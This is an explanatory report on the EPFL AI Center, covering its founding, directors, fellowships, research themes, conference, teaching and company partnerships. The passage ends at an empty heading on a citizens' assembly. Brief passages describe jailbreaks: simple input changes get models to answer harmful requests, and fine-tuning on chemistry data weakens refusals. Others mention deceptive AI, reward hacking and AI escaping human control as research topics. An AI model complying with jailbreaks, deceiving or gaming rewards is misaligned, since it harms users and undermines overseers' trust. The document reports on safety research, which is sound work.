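# The EPFL AI Center: founding, leadership, research and partnership with the ETH AI Center

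## When was the EPFL AI Center founded, and who runs it?

The EPFL AI Center, which opened in November 2023, coordinates research, teaching and industry work on artificial intelligence at EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. It has a small staff and more than 100 affiliated professors, who have their own laboratories elsewhere at EPFL. The Center and the ETH AI Center in Zurich together lead Switzerland's national programme on open foundation models. Foundation models, such as the language models behind chatbots, are large AI models trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses.

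EPFL and ETH Zurich, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, belong to the ETH Domain along with several federal research institutes. The ETH Board supervises the Domain and allocates funds within it, and EPFL's president reports to the board. EPFL has over 12,500 students and 6,500 employees, according to *Executive Director* (2026), its job notice for the Center.

The AI Center is a cross-school centre. EPFL's teaching and research take place in five schools (basic sciences; engineering; life sciences; computer and communication sciences; architecture, civil and environmental engineering) and two colleges, one for the humanities and one for the management of technology, and centres are a separate kind of unit. Under the 2025 version of EPFL's *Ordinance on the Organisation of the Ecole polytechnique fédérale de Lausanne* (2004), a centre whose work falls mainly within one school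 belongs to that school. A centre that cuts across the schools belongs to a vice-presidency, and its main task is to pool expertise on topics that matter to EPFL's standing. EPFL's Direction, made up of the president and six vice-presidents, decides how such a centre operates and how long it lasts.

### The older bodies of 2019 and 2020

Some accounts wrongly date the Center to around 2020, probably because two older EPFL bodies started at about that time.

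One is the Center for Intelligent Systems (CIS), which EPFL established in October 2019, according to *EPFL's CIS for the development of intelligent systems*, a profile by GGBA, an agency that promotes western Switzerland to business. EPFL announced the launch on 11 May 2020 in an article that Science|Business reprinted as *EPFL launches Center for Intelligent Systems*. CIS was to be a platform for promoting research in machine learning, data science, computer vision, robotics and cyber-physical systems (physical machinery controlled by software). The schools of Engineering, Computer and Communication Sciences, and Basic Sciences founded it. GGBA credits all five schools, which fits the later CIS better than the original one, since the School of Architecture, Civil and Environmental Engineering had joined by early 2021 and the School of Life Sciences joined that March.

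By then CIS had more than 70 associated laboratories and a scientific committee of 18 professors representing the five schools, according to EPFL's *CIS 2021 Highlights* (2021). Pierre Vandergheynst became academic director in 2021 for a four-year term, and Jan Kerschgens, the executive director at the launch, stayed in that post. CIS mainly brought people together. It ran one seminar series in which EPFL professors presented their work to each other, another for companies, and a monthly online exchange with RIKEN AIP, a Japanese research centre for AI. Its colloquia with outside speakers drew over 850 participants in 2021. It also held a two-day conference on digital twins, which are computer replicas of physical objects or processes, and started AI4Science, a fellowship programme for postdoctoral researchers who would each work between two laboratories.

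The research stayed in the laboratories. In the first months, for example, a discussion at CIS led to the idea for Coughvid, an app meant to recognise the dry cough of COVID-19 from a sound recording. But David Atienza, an engineering professor on the CIS steering committee, developed the app in his own Embedded Systems Lab with students from three schools. The AI Center works in much the same way.

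The other body is EPFL's unit in ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, a network of machine-learning researchers that dates from December 2018. ELLIS inaugurated 30 units, including Lausanne's, in an online ceremony on 15 September 2020. A committee of scientists from several countries had picked the units for scientific excellence. EPFL (2020) reported that Pascal Frossard became the unit's director and that Kerschgens became its executive director alongside his job at CIS. Frossard later co-founded the AI Center, which now hosts the unit, so the unit's founding date could easily be mistaken for the Center's.

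### What became of CIS

EPFL does not seem to have announced that the AI Center succeeded CIS. The statement that opened the Center in 2023 does not mention CIS. The evidence that it did succeed CIS is therefore circumstantial, though fairly strong.

CIS is no longer part of EPFL's structure. EPFL's *Organisation Chart 2025* (2025), which covers the vice-presidency for academic affairs as of December 2025, lists the AI Center among the centres and platforms but not CIS. EPFL's *Organisation Chart 2026* (2026) for the vice-presidency for strategic initiatives doesn't list CIS either. The ELLIS unit has also changed hosts. EPFL described it as part of CIS in May 2020 and as working "in synergy with" CIS that September. By May 2026, ELLIS (2026) placed it "within the EPFL AI Center".

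CIS and the AI Center also share many people. Ali Sayed, then dean of engineering, spoke for CIS at its launch, and Amir Zamir and Anne-Florence Bitbol joined its scientific committee in 2021. All three are now affiliated professors of the AI Center. Atienza, of the Coughvid app, is now the associate vice-president the Center reports to. Like CIS, the Center runs a seminar series, offers fellowships and acts as a contact point for industry.

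The Center probably took over the role of CIS, but it is less clear how and when CIS ended. EPFL may have let CIS lapse in 2025, when Vandergheynst's four-year term would have ended, or it may have merged the two earlier. Under the ordinance, the Direction has to approve the closure of a centre, so a formal decision may well exist even though EPFL did not publicize it.

### The opening in November 2023

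*Opening of the new EPFL AI Center* (Rochat, 2023) announced the Center on 14 November 2023. Deirdre Rochat wrote the text for EPFL's School of Computer and Communication Sciences and later became the Center's head of communication. The Direction must have approved the Center some time before the announcement.

The announcement described the Center as a "hub" that would draw on the many people already working on AI across all of EPFL's schools. Marcel Salathé, one of the two founding directors, said it would coordinate a wide range of activities, including new teaching programmes, strategic initiatives and the Applied Machine Learning Days, EPFL's annual AI conference. Frossard, the other founding director, argued that AI now affects so many parts of life that a university can only handle it responsibly through close collaboration.

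The announcement's first sentence says the Center would explore how "safe and effective AI" can drive technological innovation that benefits every part of society. This doesn't commit the Center to safety research, since it presents safe AI as a means to innovation and would also fit an institute that did no research on AI safety. Rochat also linked the Center to the Bletchley Declaration, which Switzerland and other countries had signed earlier that month at the AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom. The signatories agreed to identify shared AI risks, build a scientific understanding of them and develop policies across borders to reduce them. Rochat wrote that the Center's work "reflects" such initiatives, but the announcement included no team, research agenda or budget for safety.

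The mission that the Center has since adopted has three parts, which EPFL AI Center's *Pioneering AI, transforming futures* sets out under an overall aim of "trustworthy, accessible, and inclusive AI":

- In research, the Center is to keep EPFL and Switzerland at the forefront of AI and of its application to other sciences.
- In education, it is to coordinate the teaching of AI across EPFL and to offer training that people can take up when they need it.
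- In innovation, it is to connect EPFL with Swiss companies and public bodies, as a neutral source of expertise.

"Trustworthy" has more or less replaced "safe" since 2023. It is a broader word that can cover privacy, fairness or openness as easily as protection against dangerous systems.

### The academic directors

Frossard is a professor of electrical engineering who has headed EPFL's LTS4 laboratory since April 2003, after working at an IBM research centre in New York State. He works on methods in interpretable machine learning, computer vision, image representation and graph signal processing, the analysis of data that sit on the nodes of a network. Salathé is a digital epidemiologist in both the School of Life Sciences and the School of Computer and Communication Sciences. He contributed to DP3T, a COVID-19 contact-tracing protocol that avoids collecting people's data in one place.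 He also co-founded the Applied Machine Learning Days and founded the EPFL Extension School, which teaches digital skills.

It is not entirely clear whether they still share the directorship. In April 2025, EPFL's *Operations Manager* (2025), another job notice for the Center, still referred to "Academic Directors" in the plural. That October, EPFL's research repository listed both men as academic co-directors, with no end date, in its entries *Frossard, Pascal* and *Salathé, Marcel*. In November 2025, the repository's record for the Center itself, *AI Center*, listed only Frossard as director. This may mean little, because such database fields often hold just one name.

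The evidence from 2026 points the same way but doesn't settle the matter. In May the Center's website called the two "our founders", and its team list had no academic director. "Founders" could suggest that both had moved on, but the word is accurate whatever posts they hold now. Salathé's EPFL staff page, *Marcel Salathé*, still listed him as attached to the Center that month. In July, though, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Organization* page did not list him among the Center's representatives on the steering committee of the Initiative, the national programme on foundation models. It named Frossard, Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut, the last two being the EPFL professors who help lead the programme's language model.

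So Frossard is very probably still an academic director, and perhaps the only one, although Salathé held the title as late as October 2025 and EPFL has apparently never announced a departure. In 2025 Frossard was also academic co-director of the Swiss Data Science Center, a national centre, and EPFL's chart of February 2026 shows his name beside it.

### The executive director and the staff

The academic directors are professors who also run laboratories, and an executive director handles the daily management. Scarlet Schwiderski-Grosche held that post in May 2026. EPFL had advertised it on 19 January 2026 as a full-time, fixed-term job. The executive director would carry out the Center's strategy with the academic direction and EPFL's management, raise money from public and private sources, and develop programmes with industry and for technology transfer. The job also covered relations with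 companies, government agencies and charities, public events, and the Center's budget. EPFL asked for a doctorate in a field related to AI and at least five years of experience in AI or the technology industry.

Amina Chebira took over on 1 October 2026. The Center announced this in a short notice with its article *Apertus 1.5* (2026), about a new release of the Swiss language model, and described her as experienced in strategy, operations and technology programmes in both academia and industry. It isn't clear how Schwiderski-Grosche fits into this sequence. The January advertisement may have started a search for her successor, or she may have been hired through it and stayed only a few months.

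EPFL has changed how the center is managed. In April 2025 it sought an operations manager, preferably with a doctorate in AI, to work directly under the academic directors and carry out the fundraising strategy. When it advertised the job again in June 2026, it wanted someone with a background in business administration or finance to keep the accounts and only support the fundraising, at 80 per cent of full time. The executive director is now responsible for strategy and fundraising. EPFL's June *Operations Manager* notice gives a start date of 1 October 2026, the same as Chebira's. Both versions of the operations job came with one-year renewable contracts.

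In May 2026 the Center listed 14 people: Schwiderski-Grosche, two heads of communication, two project managers, a programme leader, a programme manager, an industry liaison officer, a grant specialist, three administrative assistants and two event managers for the Applied Machine Learning Days. The office organises, funds and publicises activities, and none of its staff has a research title.

### Reporting line and budget

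As a cross-school centre, the AI Center belongs to the vice-presidency for academic affairs. In December 2025 its directors reported to Atienza, the associate vice-president for centres and platforms. Atienza reported to Ambrogio Fasoli, the vice-president for academic affairs, who is also the provost and the president's deputy. Fasoli reports to the president, Anna Fontcuberta i Morral, who previously held Atienza's post and recommended Vandergheynst to lead CIS while she was in it.

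Outside the Center, EPFL's vice-presidency for strategic initiatives has its own strategic lead for AI initiatives, Martin Rajman, who also sits on the executive committee of the Swiss AI Initiative.

No figure for the Center's budget appears to be public, though the job notices all include managing the budget and reporting on it. Some of the money presumably comes from the academic vice-presidency, since under EPFL's rules the president distributes funds to the vice-presidents, who distribute them further. Some must come from outside, since every notice also includes fundraising. The proportions are unknown. In its version of the opening announcement, EPFL promised that the Center would report its progress "transparently" on its website, and it would be reasonable to include a yearly budget total there.

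### Affiliated faculty and the ELLIS unit

The Center's influence within EPFL comes from its affiliated professors. They belong to all five schools and both colleges, whereas CIS never included the colleges. EPFL AI Center's *Faculty members* lists each professor's laboratory, school and research areas, which vary widely. Some of the professors specialize in AI, while others mainly use it. Boi Faltings heads an artificial intelligence laboratory, Auke Ijspeert works on biorobotics, Aleksandra Radenovic runs a laboratory of nanoscale biology, and Andreas Läuchli is a theoretical physicist.

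The Center sets out no application procedure, criteria or membership duties there. The list suggests a fairly loose tie, in which a professor whose work touches on AI agrees to appear under the Center's name. In return, the Center offers to serve as a hub for large research initiatives and collaborations among several laboratories. Affiliation does not change a professor's place in the institution. Under EPFL's ordinance, teaching staff and the doctoral students and scientific staff who work with them remain under the authority of their school.

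The Center's count of its professors has gone up slightly. The faculty page put it at "over 100" in September 2026, and by 18 November the site's menu, as it appears above *Matthieu Wyart awarded ERC Synergy Grant* (Machado, 2026), had "Over 110 professors". Both numbers are round minimums, so a handful of new names could account for the change, and it doesn't show that ten professors joined in two months. Nor does the count measure the Center's own research capacity. For example, Machado's article reports that €4 million of a European Research Council grant will go to the team of the EPFL physicist Matthieu Wyart over six years, but the Center's part is only to publish the news.

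The ELLIS unit is a smaller and more selective group. In May 2026 it had 37 members, whom the network classes as 20 Fellows, 11 Scholars and 6 Members. Frossard has directed it since 2020. ELLIS credits the unit with more than 100 joint publications with researchers elsewhere in the network, and with mentoring over 30 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, many of them jointly supervised with units in other cities such as Oxford, Tübingen and Vienna. Its research covers AI for health, AI for the natural sciences and the theory of machine learning. ELLIS's *Unit Lausanne* gives the unit's founding date as 15 September 2020, three years before the AI Center that hosts it was founded.

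## What research does it support, and how much of it concerns safety and trustworthiness?

The Center supports research mainly by helping to pay young researchers, many of whom work between laboratories. It also groups EPFL's AI research under seven themes, sets up partnerships with other institutes and runs events where researchers meet. Much of the research associated with it concerns trustworthiness in a broad sense, such as whether people can see how a model reaches an answer, or whether the model knows the laws and customs of the user's country. Far less concerns the risks of advanced AI. The most substantial alignment study by researchers on the Center's list does not name the Center as a funder.

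The Center can make some projects cheaper, especially those that need two laboratories, but it cannot tell professors what to study because they run their own laboratories.

### The postdoctoral fellowship

The Center influences research most directly through its postdoctoral fellowship. The first call closed on 29 November 2024, according to the EPFL AI Center's *New Call for Postdoctoral Fellowships*. The second closed on 3 November 2025, and EPFL set a deadline of 9 November 2026 for the third. The Swiss AI Initiative supported both later calls.

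*EPFL AI Center and Swiss AI Initiative Postdoctoral Fellowships 2026-2027* (Ogar, 2026) sets out the terms of the third call. Applicants needed a doctorate in computer science, physics, engineering, applied mathematics or another field relevant to AI, received no more than two years before the deadline. Final-year doctoral students could apply if they would finish before the fellowship began. There were no restrictions on nationality or age. People already at EPFL were eligible, but external applicants had priority.

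Before applying, each candidate had to find two professors affiliated with the Center and agree on a project with them, which let the professors veto topics before selection began. Candidates were then selected mainly for excellence, judged by academic record and professional accomplishments. Fellows work with several laboratories, develop their own research agenda and take part in the Center's community activities. In the first two calls, fellowships lasted at most two years.

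The funding terms seem to have become less generous. EPFL (2025) wrote in its announcement of the second call that the programme "covers the salary" of the fellow and adds CHF 5,000 a year for research costs and travel. Under the third call, the programme pays about half the salary and the host laboratories pay the rest. The CHF 5,000 is now a maximum, which fellows have to justify in their budgets. This could be a real cut, or the earlier announcements may have simplified the terms.

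The postdoctoral programme probably had five fellows before its third call closed. EPFL AI Center's *Postdoctoral Fellows* names two, Orr Paradise and Linus Bleistein. EPFL AI Center's *Our Fellows & Researchers* listed seven postdoctoral researchers in October 2026 but did not mark which were fellows of the programme. Five of the seven have two or more host professors, as the programme requires, and the other two have one.

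The programme is small. A postdoctoral researcher in one EPFL laboratory starts at around CHF 88,000 a year. At that salary, a fellow would cost the programme about CHF 49,000 a year under the third call's terms, including the research allowance, and five would cost roughly CHF 245,000. By comparison, Matthieu Wyart's European Research Council grant averages about €670,000 a year.

### Fellowships for doctoral students

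The Center and the Swiss AI Initiative also ran a PhD fellowship call in 2026 for EPFL doctoral students in their second to fourth years. According to the EPFL AI Center, an affiliated professor had to apply on the student's behalf with a short research proposal and a CV, and the money goes towards the student's salary. Since these students already have a supervisor and a topic, the fellowship probably speeds up existing research more than it starts new research.

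At least one paper, *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) from EPFL's Natural Language Processing (NLP) Lab, acknowledges the programme's support for one of its authors, Ayush. This is presumably Ayush Kumar Tarun, a student of Antoine Bosselut, who is on the Center's list. The paper also acknowledges the Swiss National Science Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Sony, Google and the European Union, among others, so the Center was one of many funders. The paper is about multimodal training data, not safety.

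The Center lists 29 doctoral students and nine visiting ones but doesn't show which hold a fellowship. Some of the visitors may have come through a separate Swiss AI Initiative scheme. *Swiss AI Initiative Visiting PhD Programme 2026 at EPFL, Switzerland* describes stays of three to six months with CHF 2,500 a month and access to the Alps supercomputer.

### The research initiatives and AITHYRA

EPFL AI Center's *Research initiatives* sets out seven themes:

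- AI for Health aims to improve prevention, care and patient outcomes, through long-term partnerships between AI researchers and health experts.
- AI for Science applies AI to problems in fields such as biology, chemistry, physics and climate research.
- AI for Robotics aims at robots that learn from their surroundings, adapt to new tasks and work with people.
- AI for Education covers tutoring systems, personalised learning and new ways to assess students.
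- AI and Sustainability covers both the use of AI on environmental problems and the energy efficiency of AI itself.
- AI Fundamentals covers the mathematics of AI, new algorithms and experiments that help explain how models behave.
- AI for Society aims to make AI "ethical, safe, trustworthy and aligned with societal values", while balancing transparency against privacy.

The descriptions list no leaders, budgets or deadlines, and they mostly give examples of what projects could include, so the initiatives look more like headings for work that professors already do than programmes with their own staff. This matters most for AI for Society, the only initiative with safety in its stated aim. The Center calls it "transversal", meaning that the other six should each apply its principles in their own way. That could spread good practice widely, but it could also leave nobody in particular responsible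 for safety.

The partnership with AITHYRA, the biomedical AI institute of the Austrian Academy of Sciences, is more concrete. EPFL AI Center (2025) announced the partnership on 24 October 2025. Bruno Correia, an EPFL engineering professor who uses computers to design proteins, became an adjunct principal investigator at AITHYRA and coordinates two joint projects. One develops machine-learned representations of proteins, which should help researchers design new proteins and predict how they interact. The other uses generative AI to design small molecules, the type of compound in most ordinary drugs.

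Neither the Center nor AITHYRA (2025), which published almost the same text, gave a budget. Several students on the Center's list work with Correia on protein design, molecule design or drug discovery. Rebecca Neeser, for example, combines methods that learn from known molecules with methods that use the three-dimensional shape of the protein site where a drug would bind. But the Center does not say whether any of them belong to the joint projects.

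### What the Center means by "trustworthy"

The Center often uses the word "trustworthy" but has apparently never published a definition, so its meaning has to be inferred from the language around it. The Center's *Advancing AI in Research* refers to "robust, explainable, and ethical AI", and the Center uses "ethical and responsible" when it introduces its professors. It was a little more specific in the first two fellowship calls, where it asked fellows to examine bias, privacy and fairness critically and to mitigate the possible social effects of their research.

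A trustworthy system, in the Center's sense, works reliably, is understandable to people, treats them fairly and protects their data. These are mostly properties of a system in ordinary use. The Center's texts on research contain nothing specific about systems that might deceive their developers, help someone build a weapon or escape human control.

The list of fellows and researchers gives a rough idea of how much of the research concerns safety. Six of the 45 people on it have a topic heading that mentions safety, robustness, alignment or interpretability, and Paradise, whose heading mentions verification, could be a seventh. About twice as many work on medicine, biology or drug design. Only the doctoral student Raghav Singhal's heading includes "AI safety & alignment". The headings are not very reliable, though. Andi Nika's is "Safe and Robust AI", but his project is about organising groups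 of language models to solve complex tasks well. Tarun's is computational chemistry and biology, which hardly fits a student in a language laboratory and may be a copying error.

### Cultural knowledge and evaluation: INCLUDE

EPFL is strong in research on language coverage, and INCLUDE is the best-known example of this work. Developers have often tested models in other languages by translating English questions, which shows whether a model understands the language but not whether it knows about the places where people speak it. The EPFL AI Center's *Beyond translation* (2025) describes someone who asks a chatbot in Greek about local traffic rules and gets an answer in fluent Greek based on British law.

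*INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) avoids translation by taking its questions from local exams. The version in the proceedings of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, describes a collection of 197,243 questions with answers. The main contributors and advisers came from EPFL, ETH Zurich, the Swiss AI Initiative and Cohere For AI, the research group of the company Cohere. Dozens of other people contributed data.

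A successor, *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), has over 220,000 questions in 91 languages from 86 countries. It sorts them into four kinds: questions with the same answer everywhere, questions whose answer depends on the country, questions about well-documented local facts, and questions that depend on knowledge found mainly in local sources. Each question also has an English translation. A model that answers correctly in English but not in the original language probably has trouble with the language, while one that fails in both probably lacks the knowledge.

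The leading models generally did worst on local knowledge, and average multilingual accuracy scores hid large differences between languages and regions. This result is useful for trustworthiness because users can't easily spot a fluent wrong answer about local law. It has little bearing on whether a very capable model would be safe.

The Center reported on the original INCLUDE, but there is no sign that it funded the work. Bosselut, one of the senior researchers, has since won outside funding for related work. EPFL AI Center's *EPFL Professors named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows* (2025) reports that he and two colleagues each received USD 500,000 over three years from Schmidt Sciences, an American non-profit. His project is to improve language models for languages with little training data.

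### Interpretability: MiCRo and DeCoR

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model. To help with this, Bosselut's NLP Lab and Martin Schrimpf's NeuroAI Lab built MiCRo, a model whose parts have recognisable jobs. Every layer contains four modules, for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge, according to Netzwoche's *EPFL entwickelt Sprachmodell nach dem Vorbild des Gehirns* (2026). A router chooses a module for each word, and the choice can change from layer to layer. In a question about splitting a restaurant bill with a friend who has lost his job, the router should send the numbers to the logic module and the words about the friend's feelings to the social one.

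The researchers checked the division of labour among MiCRo's modules with a method neuroscientists use to find the brain regions that handle a skill, which compares activity during hard and easy tasks. They gave MiCRo demanding mathematical problems and looked at which modules became most active. Badr AlKhamissi, the doctoral student who led the work, said that the method identified the right modules. The result is encouraging but not very surprising, since the team had trained each module to resemble a particular brain region.

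MiCRo also lets users strengthen or suppress a module directly instead of asking for a different style in the prompt. But the routing shows only which module handled a word, not what the module did with it. A model could send a sentence to the "social" module and still reach a bad conclusion for reasons nobody can see.

The EPFL AI Center republished EPFL's article on MiCRo. AlKhamissi is on the Center's list of researchers, but the list doesn't show whether the Center paid part of his salary.

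DeCoR, which Wyart's European grant funds, studies existing models. When different models process a sentence, its translation or a picture of the same scene, their internal activity becomes similar, and nobody knows why. Machado reports that the team plans to extract this shared code for meaning and explain mathematically how it arises during training. The work is basic science, though the project description mentions AI safety as a possible benefit.

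### Robustness, privacy and provable answers

The Center most clearly funds work on trustworthiness through its two named fellows. Paradise develops "self-proving models", which must prove to a separate checking program that their answers are correct. The checker sends the model questions about each answer over several rounds, then accepts or rejects the answer. The mathematics guarantees that the checker will very probably reject a wrong answer, whatever the model replies.

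This is a stronger guarantee than most safety methods offer, because it doesn't depend on the model being honest. But it only works where someone can formally define a correct answer, as in arithmetic, circuit design or some kinds of programming. Paradise's description of the project mentions trained models that prove their arithmetic is correct. The method can't yet be used to check medical advice, let alone intentions, because no one has formally defined what makes them good.

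Bleistein works on medical AI, where data are scarce and differ between hospitals because of their equipment and habits. His algorithms are meant to reuse what a model has learned from related tasks and to identify which new data are worth collecting. They must also handle missing data, produce fair results for patients and protect privacy during learning. His project is one of the few that include privacy, which doesn't appear in any of the 45 topic headings.

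The Center has also publicised research on attacks on language models. Next to its first fellowship call, it linked to a report that EPFL researchers could get recent models to answer harmful requests by making simple changes to the input, despite the models' safety training.

### Alignment and the risks of advanced AI

Robert West's laboratory at EPFL works on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals and values that people intend. In December 2025 the EPFL Data Science & AI Lab (2025) advertised for a postdoctoral researcher to help "raise" models with good values from the start of training and build the results into Apertus, the Swiss language model. It has since filled the post.

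The laboratory published a large experiment on this idea in August 2026. A language model usually learns to predict text in pretraining and learns to behave as a helpful assistant only later, in post-training. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues suspected in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) that values added so late remain superficial.

The researchers used a classifier to rate the harmfulness of each document in a body of text of 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They selected all the harmful documents and an equal amount of harmless text, about 10 per cent of all documents. Another language model then inserted a short first-person comment into each one, based on a "constitution", a written set of principles. The comments added only about 0.55 per cent to the training text. The researchers trained several models with 3 billion parameters, including the comments throughout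 pretraining, only in its last stage, at both times or never. All the models then had the same post-training.

The early comments clearly affected the model's values. In moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, the model trained with comments throughout chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the model trained with them only late, and 18 points less often than the ordinary model. With a smaller model and less text, the gaps were only about 4 and 2 points. The method may therefore work better at larger scales, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

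For resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests, however, comments in the last stage alone worked at least as well as comments throughout. Further training could weaken this resistance. After training on 60,000 examples from a chemistry education dataset, the success rate of one set of direct harmful requests rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent, depending on the model. Mixing 3,000 safety examples into that training brought the rate back to about 2 per cent.

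The main weakness is how Minder and colleagues measured values. Small models often hedge or refuse when they write freely, so the researchers checked which of two given options each model assigned a higher probability. This does not show how a capable system would act when it had a task, tools and something to gain from deception. The researchers leave tests of strategic deception, harmful behaviour by AI agents and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by cheating) to future work with stronger models.

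The Swiss AI Initiative, the Swiss National Science Foundation and MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, supported the study or the people who worked on it. The acknowledgements do not mention the Center, but it is indirectly connected to the study. The Center helps lead the Swiss AI Initiative, and its list of researchers includes Singhal, Julian Minder and Andy Arditi, who worked on the study.

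There appears to be no public record of the Center funding or publicising any evaluation of dangerous capabilities, such as tests of whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The same goes for research on how people might lose or keep control of advanced AI. Some of the Center's more than 100 affiliated professors may well work on these subjects without its involvement, but the subjects do not appear in any of the seven initiatives or among the topics on the list of fellows and researchers.

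## What does it do in teaching, industry and public debate?

The Center runs a large annual conference, recruits company partners, helps startups and humanitarian organisations, and has organised a citizens' assembly on AI. It has less control over teaching because EPFL's schools run the degrees. The School of Computer and Communication Sciences will launch a Bachelor in Artificial Intelligence in 2027, apparently without the Center's involvement. The Center presents itself as a neutral source of expertise, but it has published no rules to protect its independence from the companies it works with.

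### Applied Machine Learning Days

Applied Machine Learning Days (AMLD), EPFL's largest annual conference, is older than the Center. In 2017, Salathé, Jaggi and West chaired the first edition, which drew 450 people to two days of talks, panels and tutorials, according to EPFL's *Applied machine learning brought together industry and academia* (2017). In 2019 it lasted four days and sold over 2,000 tickets, according to EPFL's *Machine learning helps tackle the world's "grand challenges"* (2019). EPFL students and alumni started a sister event, AMLD Africa, in 2020.

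The Center took over the conference soon after opening. Its ticket terms, *AMLD EPFL 2024*, name it as the organiser, but its *EPFL Applied Machine Learning Days* credits the School of Computer and Communication Sciences as joint leader in 2024. According to Salathé's *About AMLD*, the organising team now consists of Salathé and two of the Center's staff. The school's dean and two EPFL vice-presidents sit on an advisory board.

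Almost 2,000 delegates came in 2024, so the conference had probably reached its present size before the Center existed. The organisers don't seem to have published a headcount for 2026, but according to AMLD, the number of speakers fell from over 450 in 2024 to 291 in 2026, themed tracks from 43 to 24, workshops from 28 to 18, and countries represented from 40 to 30. One reason is that the organisers had cut the programme from four days to three.

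The 2026 edition, the tenth, took place from 10 to 12 February under a new name, the AMLD Intelligence Summit. Salathé said the organisers wanted the name to reflect the growing interplay of human and machine intelligence. The first two days included talks, an exhibition, roundtables, startup pitches and "fishbowls", in which a small group talks in the middle of an audience. The third day was for workshops, from coding classes to hackathons. The next edition is planned for 9 to 11 March 2027.

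Most of the programme is about applications, but some sessions have covered safety. The 2024 programme included a workshop on certifying trustworthy AI systems and a keynote by Aleksander Madry, then head of preparedness at OpenAI. *Applied Machine Learning Days 2026 at the SwissTech Convention Center* (Berthoud, 2026) reports that speakers in 2026 discussed the limits of large models and the standards for evaluating them.

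### Teaching and the new Bachelor

The EPFL AI Center's *Advancing AI in Education* promises "institution-wide coordination" of AI teaching. It is hard to tell what this involves in practice, because the Center doesn't describe a committee, a shared curriculum or any power over what the schools teach.

EPFL's new Bachelor in Artificial Intelligence suggests that the Center has limited influence on degrees. EPFL announced the programme on 12 November 2026, and the first students will start in autumn 2027. According to Petersen (2026), in *EPFL introduces a new Bachelor in Artificial Intelligence*, the School of Computer and Communication Sciences founded the programme, and Haitham Al Hassanieh, a professor there, is its director. The school is working on the curriculum with the Institute of Mathematics. Neither Petersen nor ICTjournal's report, *L'EPFL lance un Bachelor dédié à l'IA dès la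 rentrée 2027* (2026), mentions the Center. Some affiliated professors may well have helped to design the degree, but they would have done so as members of their schools.

Students will share their first year with computer science students and specialise from the second year, with courses on optimisation, machine learning, deep learning and foundation models. They can also take a substantial part of their electives in a field such as robotics, life sciences or the theory of AI. First-year programming courses will be in French, and all second- and third-year courses will be in English.

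Every student must take a course in AI Ethics and Policy, which will cover fairness, accountability and the wider effects of AI on society. These topics resemble what the Center means by "trustworthy". Petersen does not mention alignment or the control of advanced systems, though the detailed syllabus could still include them. EPFL is also developing minors in AI and considering a course for students of all disciplines on how to use it.

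The Center is more visible in continuing education. In May 2026, its website menu included a programme in AI product management (EPFL AI Center, *Mary-Anne Hartley*). By November, the menu had a general section on continuing education in AI and data, which linked to a course on the site EPFL shares with the University of Lausanne (Machado's article on Wyart's grant).

The Center's website also directs teachers and students to guidance on generative AI, but EPFL's Teaching Support Center provides much of it. In 2026 it published two handbooks that encourage students to ask whether AI is helping them learn or doing the learning for them, according to EPFL's *AI takes root in university curriculum* (2026). In an EPFL survey, 89 per cent of students used AI, and only 15 per cent always checked what it produced. Student delegates sent the survey to about 12,000 people and received 359 replies.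 EPFL calls the sample representative of majors and levels of study, but with a response rate of 3 per cent, students with strong views on AI could easily be overrepresented.

### What companies pay and receive

The Center's main offer to companies is its Industry Partnership Program. According to EPFL AI Center's *Industry Partnership Program*, partners get:

- access to EPFL's AI laboratories, the Swiss Data Science Center and startups, for early research or practical applications
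- priority access to industry events and research talks, and benefits at AMLD
- contact with students through internships, hackathons and recruitment
- publicity as a leader in AI innovation.

The Center doesn't publish the fee or say who chooses the research question. It invites companies to bring their "AI challenges", so the company probably proposes a problem and a laboratory decides whether to take it on.

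The Center also does not publish terms on who owns the results. EPFL's directive on research contracts includes an article on intellectual property in contracts with companies (EPFL, 2019), so ownership probably depends on each project's contract rather than on membership of the programme.

Five companies appear as partners or members in EPFL AI Center's *Advancing AI Faster, Further, Together*, but only one is named as a member of the Center's own programme. Most of the others have joined the Swiss National AI Institute (SNAI), the joint institute of EPFL and ETH Zurich:

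- Audemars Piguet, a watchmaker, belongs to both the Center's programme and SNAI. It is exploring AI in manufacturing, operations and customer service.
- Swisscom, a telecommunications company, is a strategic partner of SNAI.
- Google is an industry member of SNAI. Its charitable arm, Google.org, has also funded AI research in Switzerland.
- Julius Baer, a private bank, is an industry member of SNAI and the first financial institution to join.
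- Sony has a framework agreement with EPFL.

SNAI's strategic partners can be more involved in research than ordinary members. They can fund multi-year research projects, donate to fellowship programmes and set up "jointly coordinated research wallets", according to the institute's listing on b2match, a business networking website. "Jointly coordinated" suggests that a company has some say in how researchers spend the money.

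The Center also used to advertise an Industry Fellowship Program, meant to support young researchers working with EPFL laboratories. The program was on the website's menu in May 2026 but not in November, and there seems to have been no announcement that it had ended.

EPFL and the bank UBS launched the Startup Launchpad AI Track in June 2025. The six-month programme helps EPFL teams turn a working prototype into a product, and gives each team up to CHF 50,000, mentoring and access to UBS experts. EPFL chose the first six projects from over 50 proposals (EPFL, *Six AI startup projects selected for new Launchpad funding*, 2025).

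### Can the Center be neutral?

Some arrangements with outside partners could create conflicts of interest. For example, Google sells generative models, and its collaboration with SNAI supports research on how to evaluate them. At AMLD 2026 the themed tracks were "reserved for partners", according to AMLD's *The Event*. This gives organisations with a stake in AI a role in the programme of a university conference, though the partners may include public bodies as well as companies. Company money doesn't make the Center's advice biased, and the Center has to work with companies to help Swiss industry. Its staff do no research, which limits what a partner could gain by putting pressure on them.

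No published safeguards appear to exist specifically for these partnerships. The Center could publish what each company pays, guarantee researchers the right to publish unwelcome results, and mark which conference sessions a partner has organised. EPFL's general rules on research contracts may already cover some of this, but people outside EPFL can't easily tell how those rules apply to the Center.

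The Center has a lot to lose if people come to doubt its independence. In a survey it carried out in French-speaking Switzerland in 2025, 57 per cent of respondents highly trusted universities and research institutes to develop and use AI responsibly. Only 10 per cent highly trusted technology companies to do so.

### The Citizens' Assembly on AI

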